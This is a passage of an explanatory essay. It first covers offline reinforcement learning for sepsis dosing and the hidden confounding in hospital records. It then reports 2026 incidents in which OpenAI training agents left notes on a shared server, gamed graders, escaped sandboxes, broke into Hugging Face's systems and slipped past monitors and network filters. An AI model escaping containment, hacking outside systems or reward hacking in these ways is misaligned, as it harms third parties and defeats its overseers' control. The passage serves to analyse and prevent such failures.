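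The AI Clinician team had also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the program's advice. Gottesman and colleagues drew similar graphs for a policy they had learned, for random doses and for no treatment. In all three, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the policy. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the doses given to patients who lived. Researchers still present this kind of evidence. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes a later system whose developers tested it on the records of nearly 11,000 patients and again found lower mortality where care had matched its recommendations.

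### Causes that the records don't contain

Doctors see things at the bedside that never reach a database. Suppose they can recognise severe cases that look the same as mild ones in the records, and that a drug helps both groups:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
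| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

A program that can't tell the groups apart calculates a death rate of 33% for treated patients and 20% for untreated ones, so it estimates that the drug increases deaths. A million more records of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Gottesman and colleagues say that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every such hidden cause, so researchers have to rely on doctors' knowledge of the disease.

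BCOOLER avoided much of this problem when it explored, because it chose settings partly at random. Random choices do not depend on the weather or the number of people in the building.

Algorithms can also overvalue treatments that doctors rarely tried, just as Jeen found that agents trained on recordings overvalued unfamiliar actions. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to the sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Many of those patients had died after aggressive treatment, and the records held almost no examples of minimal treatment. Komorowski and colleagues had guarded against this error by leaving out rare transitions. In their reply, they report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, the recommended action was still one that doctors had seldom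 chosen.

Their reply also defends the model's accuracy by noting that 22.47% of simulated patients died under the doctors' own decisions, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the cooling network that ignored its settings also predicted the old controller's results well. Accuracy under the doctors' decisions shows that the model has learned what happens when doctors treat patients as usual, but not that it can predict what would happen if they followed the program.

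Small design choices can also change which treatments an algorithm recommends. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, learned a policy, then repeated this with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that a different sepsis algorithm was similarly sensitive to its inputs, the length of each step, the reward and the random seed. When policies recommend different treatments for the same patient, at most one of those treatments can be the best, and the records are a poor way to decide which.

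### From records to the bedside

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues call the program a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly, and say it needs testing in clinical trials. They also mention a randomised trial, published after their paper, in which giving a vasopressor earlier improved control of shock. That result supports the general direction of the program's advice, but the trial did not test the program.

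The Imperial team has since moved toward hospital use in stages. In the first study, XP1, the program ran in "shadow mode", with off-duty doctors reviewing its advice on batches of patient data. The Syfrah listing for the second, XP2, describes a plan to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants, including the doctors. A study this small may reveal dangerous advice or software faults, but it can't show whether patients live longer. To reliably detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group.

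As of October 2026, no prospective trial seems to have shown that patients do better when doctors follow the doses such a program recommends. Some researchers are instead studying how doctors respond to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested this with the AI Clinician's suggestions for 24 patient scenarios. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) study a related question in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

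Prospective evidence exists for programs that warn doctors about sepsis without choosing a dose. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one such program, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient visits. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Doctors were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, so some of this difference may have other causes. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used rival, caught only 33% of cases when independent researchers tested it.

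### What logs can replace

Gottesman and colleagues think researchers should still use hospital records, and compare ignoring the records to telling a doctor never to learn from other doctors. Where doctors already treat similar patients differently, and the records include their reasons, a program can help identify which of those treatments worked best. It can also suggest small changes worth testing. The closer a new policy stays to existing practice, the more patients' records can be used to evaluate it, and the more reliable the estimate.

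But logs hold no outcome for an action that nobody took, so a trained model's prediction for that action is only a guess, as with the overdose at the water-treatment plant. Gottesman and colleagues write that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." At a cooling plant, an engineer can check the prediction by trying the new setting for five minutes. For sepsis, the equivalent is a randomised trial comparing doses that doctors already consider reasonable, and patients bear the consequences. Records can help doctors choose which doses to compare, which reduces the number of trials needed.

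## Software agents: training in sandboxes that are not fully closed

An engineer can restore a computer to a saved state in seconds, which a doctor can't do with a patient after a bad dose. Companies that train AI agents to write code, fill in spreadsheets or search the web can therefore let them practice much as they would in a game. An agent can wreck its practice machine thousands of times, and each time a program deletes the machine and starts a new copy. This is harmless as long as the agent's actions affect only that machine. In 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly got outside their practice machines, and in July they broke into another company's systems.

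### How a language model learns to use a computer

A software agent runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text. The model reads an instruction, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the environment an agent practises in from the task it has to do there. One environment can serve many tasks. In a copy of an online shop, an agent could practise finding the cheapest kettle or cancelling an order.

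A typical trial has four steps:

1. A program starts a fresh copy of a machine or website from a saved state.
2. The agent receives an instruction and works on it until it finishes or reaches a limit.
3. An automatic grader checks the result, for example by running tests on the agent's code.
4. The program deletes the copy, and training uses the score to adjust the model.

A common way to adjust the model, also used in World-Gymnast, is to score each attempt against the average of several from the same starting state. World-Gymnast needed a video model to repeat that state exactly, but a software environment only has to be copied.

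Copies and resets are therefore almost as easy as in a game, but trials are slower. An agent may have to wait for a program to compile or a page to load, and a large model has to write every command. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lists expensive trials, rare rewards and safety limits on exploration among the main obstacles to this kind of training. Running many copies at once makes up for some of the lost speed. If a trial takes half an hour, 2,000 copies produce 96,000 trials a day and would need about seven weeks to match AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. Laboratories seldom publish how many trials they actually run.

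The grader is also less reliable than the rules of Go, which leave no doubt about who won. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. This is *reward hacking*, or getting the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

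### What a reset leaves behind

Restoring the practice machine undoes only what happened on that machine.

| What the agent did | After the machine is restored |
|---|---|
| Deleted a file on the practice machine | The file is back |
| Left a file on a server that other trials also use | The file is still there, and other agents can read it |
| Sent an email | The recipient still has it |
| Made a payment | The money has gone, and only the recipient or a bank can return it |
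| Changed data on someone else's server | The data stay changed until the owner notices and repairs them |

These are irreversible states, like those Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had to avoid, but here the agent can usually keep working while someone else deals with the consequences. Xu recommends letting agents look things up freely but requiring further checks, or a person's approval, before they do anything irreversible.

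Cutting the machine off completely would prevent all this, but many tasks need something from outside. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes the company's compromise. Each trial ran in its own isolated container, with a command line, a browser and tools for installing software. Some containers had no internet access, while others could reach web content through a controlled cache. Agents installed software from an internal server, shared by many trials, that held copies of public packages.

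### May and June: notes between training trials

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time. It tried to get out of the sandbox through the package server and failed, but happened to leave a file there.

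Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a missing database file and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet, helped partly by what they had read there.

At the end of each trial, a program deleted the agent's machine but not its notes on the shared server. Later agents could start from what earlier ones had found, so the trials were no longer separate.

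Impossible tasks also distort the scoring. Suppose eight agents attempt a task, and one gets full marks by cheating while the other seven fail. Under World-Gymnast's formula, the cheating attempt scores about +2.6. If four of the others had succeeded honestly, it would have scored about +0.8. This kind of training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks that can't be completed honestly.

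OpenAI doesn't attribute its agents' behaviour to this formula, but it found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July break-in. Training then reinforced the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. OpenAI believes these began because it had trained agents to work in teams on other tasks.

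Another team found something similar while training an agent on Alibaba Cloud's servers. According to the website AI Productivity, the cloud provider's firewall flagged probing of the internal network, connections to outside addresses and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or stolen passwords, but concluded that the agent had developed the behaviour during reinforcement learning without being asked to.

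### July: an evaluation reaches Hugging Face

The July break-in happened during an evaluation, which measures what a model can do without training it. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Agent activity had already taken down the package server on July 4. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt it, which also erased the notes, and restarted the evaluations. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. These agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks the first board existed, and rebuilding the server did not remove whatever the model had learned.

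Some agents then found a new way onto the internet and searched for solutions to their tasks. Between July 10 and 13, they used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

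*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board from July 7 to 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

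The agents' written reasoning shows that they most often joined to learn how the ExploitGym grader worked so they could trick it. They had found a general way to obtain the right answers within hours, but they had read the test's public description and concluded that the grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

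Impossible tasks seem to have contributed here too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical and went back to their own work instead of taking part.

Hugging Face had to deal with the results of OpenAI's trials. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the complaint alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. The headline says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, but the article reports the state's allegations.

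### A pause, then another escape

After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI then began requiring a monitor for every training run or evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. The monitor is a program that reads the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This addresses the scoring problem, because an honest attempt at an impossible task can then earn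 some reward.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* draws on OpenAI's report to describe the next escape, which happened during a training run on September 20. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for information about a person who had written a blog post, but its search tool returned unrelated results. It guessed that the question came from a known benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy and looked for the answer there. When that failed, it found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

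This did far less harm than the July attack, but it is in some ways better evidence about training. OpenAI had already tightened its controls. The reward signal correctly penalised the behaviour, but a penalty comes after an attempt, so it can only discourage later ones. The monitor raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether it was meant to stop, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

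OpenAI had approved the run based on a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run in a particular setting. The case assumed that the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. OpenAI abandoned training that model and, five days after the escape, announced a pause in all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

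Training resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, which is the time since the escape. The California complaint puts it at five days, apparently counting from the announcement.

In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The software running the model must get permission from the central system before each response. Once somebody decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds, and if the central system fails, the models stop too. The system would have saved little of the two and a half hours in September if staff had been just as unsure whether to stop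 the run.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the latest arrangements also give outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements came in the same week as the California lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had disclosed only 27 of those cases. No court has tested those claims yet.

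### Replacing the web with a copy

One response to these incidents is to remove the connection and simulate whatever the agent needs. A practice mail server can accept messages without delivering them, and a practice bank can move imaginary money. Engineers can reset both after every trial. A learned world model could even simulate a website, though it might generate pages that the real site would never show.

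Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models no longer have internet access during training. Before it resumed training, OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its own agents try to escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression program.

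Some of these flaws allowed agents to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed them, and that its agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult or visible to the monitors. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this.

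Training on a copy of the web also brings back the reality gap. In the September run, either the stored web lacked what the agent needed or the search tool couldn't find it, and an agent that trains on such a copy may learn to distrust search or to give up early. Live websites also change their layouts, require passwords or go offline temporarily. Engineers can vary a simulated site in these ways, much as OpenAI varied the friction of a robot's fingers, but they have to think of each variation first. It is not yet clear how much skill OpenAI's agents lose by training without the live web.

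The gap can also make a sandbox less safe. The Google Drive task in May was impossible only because the designers had closed the connection it needed but left the task in. Closing a sandbox therefore also means checking that the agent can finish every task with what is inside.

### Learning from real use

The other response is to let agents work for real users and learn from what goes wrong. This removes the reality gap, because the agent is already in the setting where it has to perform. Xu describes a common version in which developers record everything an agent does, look for failures in the records, and use those failures to improve its tools or train the model on corrected examples.

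OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. OpenAI first allowed only limited use inside the company. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. Then it restored limited access.

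Real use revealed faults that simulated trials had missed. The users were OpenAI's own staff, which limited who could be affected. Engineers studied the failures and made changes between two periods of use, so the model did not learn continuously from its users. This was slower than automatic learning, but it let people decide what the model should learn from each mistake.

The method requires many more real tasks when failures are rare. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong customer record once in 10,000 tasks, and developers need 50 examples to train it not to. They would have to wait for about 500,000 real tasks, and 50 customers would lose a record. In a simulated company, the same 50 deletions would affect no real customers, provided the simulation led the agent to make the same mistake. A sensible approach is to identify failures in real use, then reproduce each of them in a sandbox, where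 the agent can practise as often as necessary.

### Were these repairable faults?

OpenAI's reports strongly support the view that the incidents came from ordinary engineering mistakes. Many trials shared one password for the package server. An internal team saw message-board activity in late May, but the people who led the response in July didn't understand its importance. On June 27, staff traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not run the monitors it already used elsewhere on the July evaluations, and later tests indicated that they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they were tested with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT.

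After September, OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped that escape. If one trial in 100,000 gets through a single block, at least one escape is almost certain in a million trials. If two blocks fail independently at that rate, only one trial in ten billion gets through both, and the chance of any escape in a million trials is about 1 in 10,000.

But this assumes that each trial starts without information from earlier ones. If agents can leave each other notes, one that gets through the first block can explain how, and a later agent only has to find a way through the second. Escape is then almost certain again, so preventing communication between trials is as important as blocking internet access.

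The opposing view is that useful training needs contact with real systems, so agents will always have some opening to find. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The successful escapes in OpenAI's tests support their claim. Even a sandbox with no internet connection is built from software that has flaws, and each new model may be better at finding them.

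The claim about contact is weaker. OpenAI has been training its most advanced models without the internet since October, so at least some useful training doesn't need internet access. Providing access doesn't remove the problem either. OpenAI describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol had open internet access and still took two unsanctioned actions, one of which involved another laboratory's exposed access token. The institute noted that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do online, which may have contributed.

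These faults were fixable, and OpenAI says it has fixed them. There is much less reason to think they were the last, since its tests kept finding more. The strongest argument for contact with real systems during training is that an agent that has practised only with simulated email and money will send its first real message and make its first real payment while working for somebody, when a reset can't undo either.
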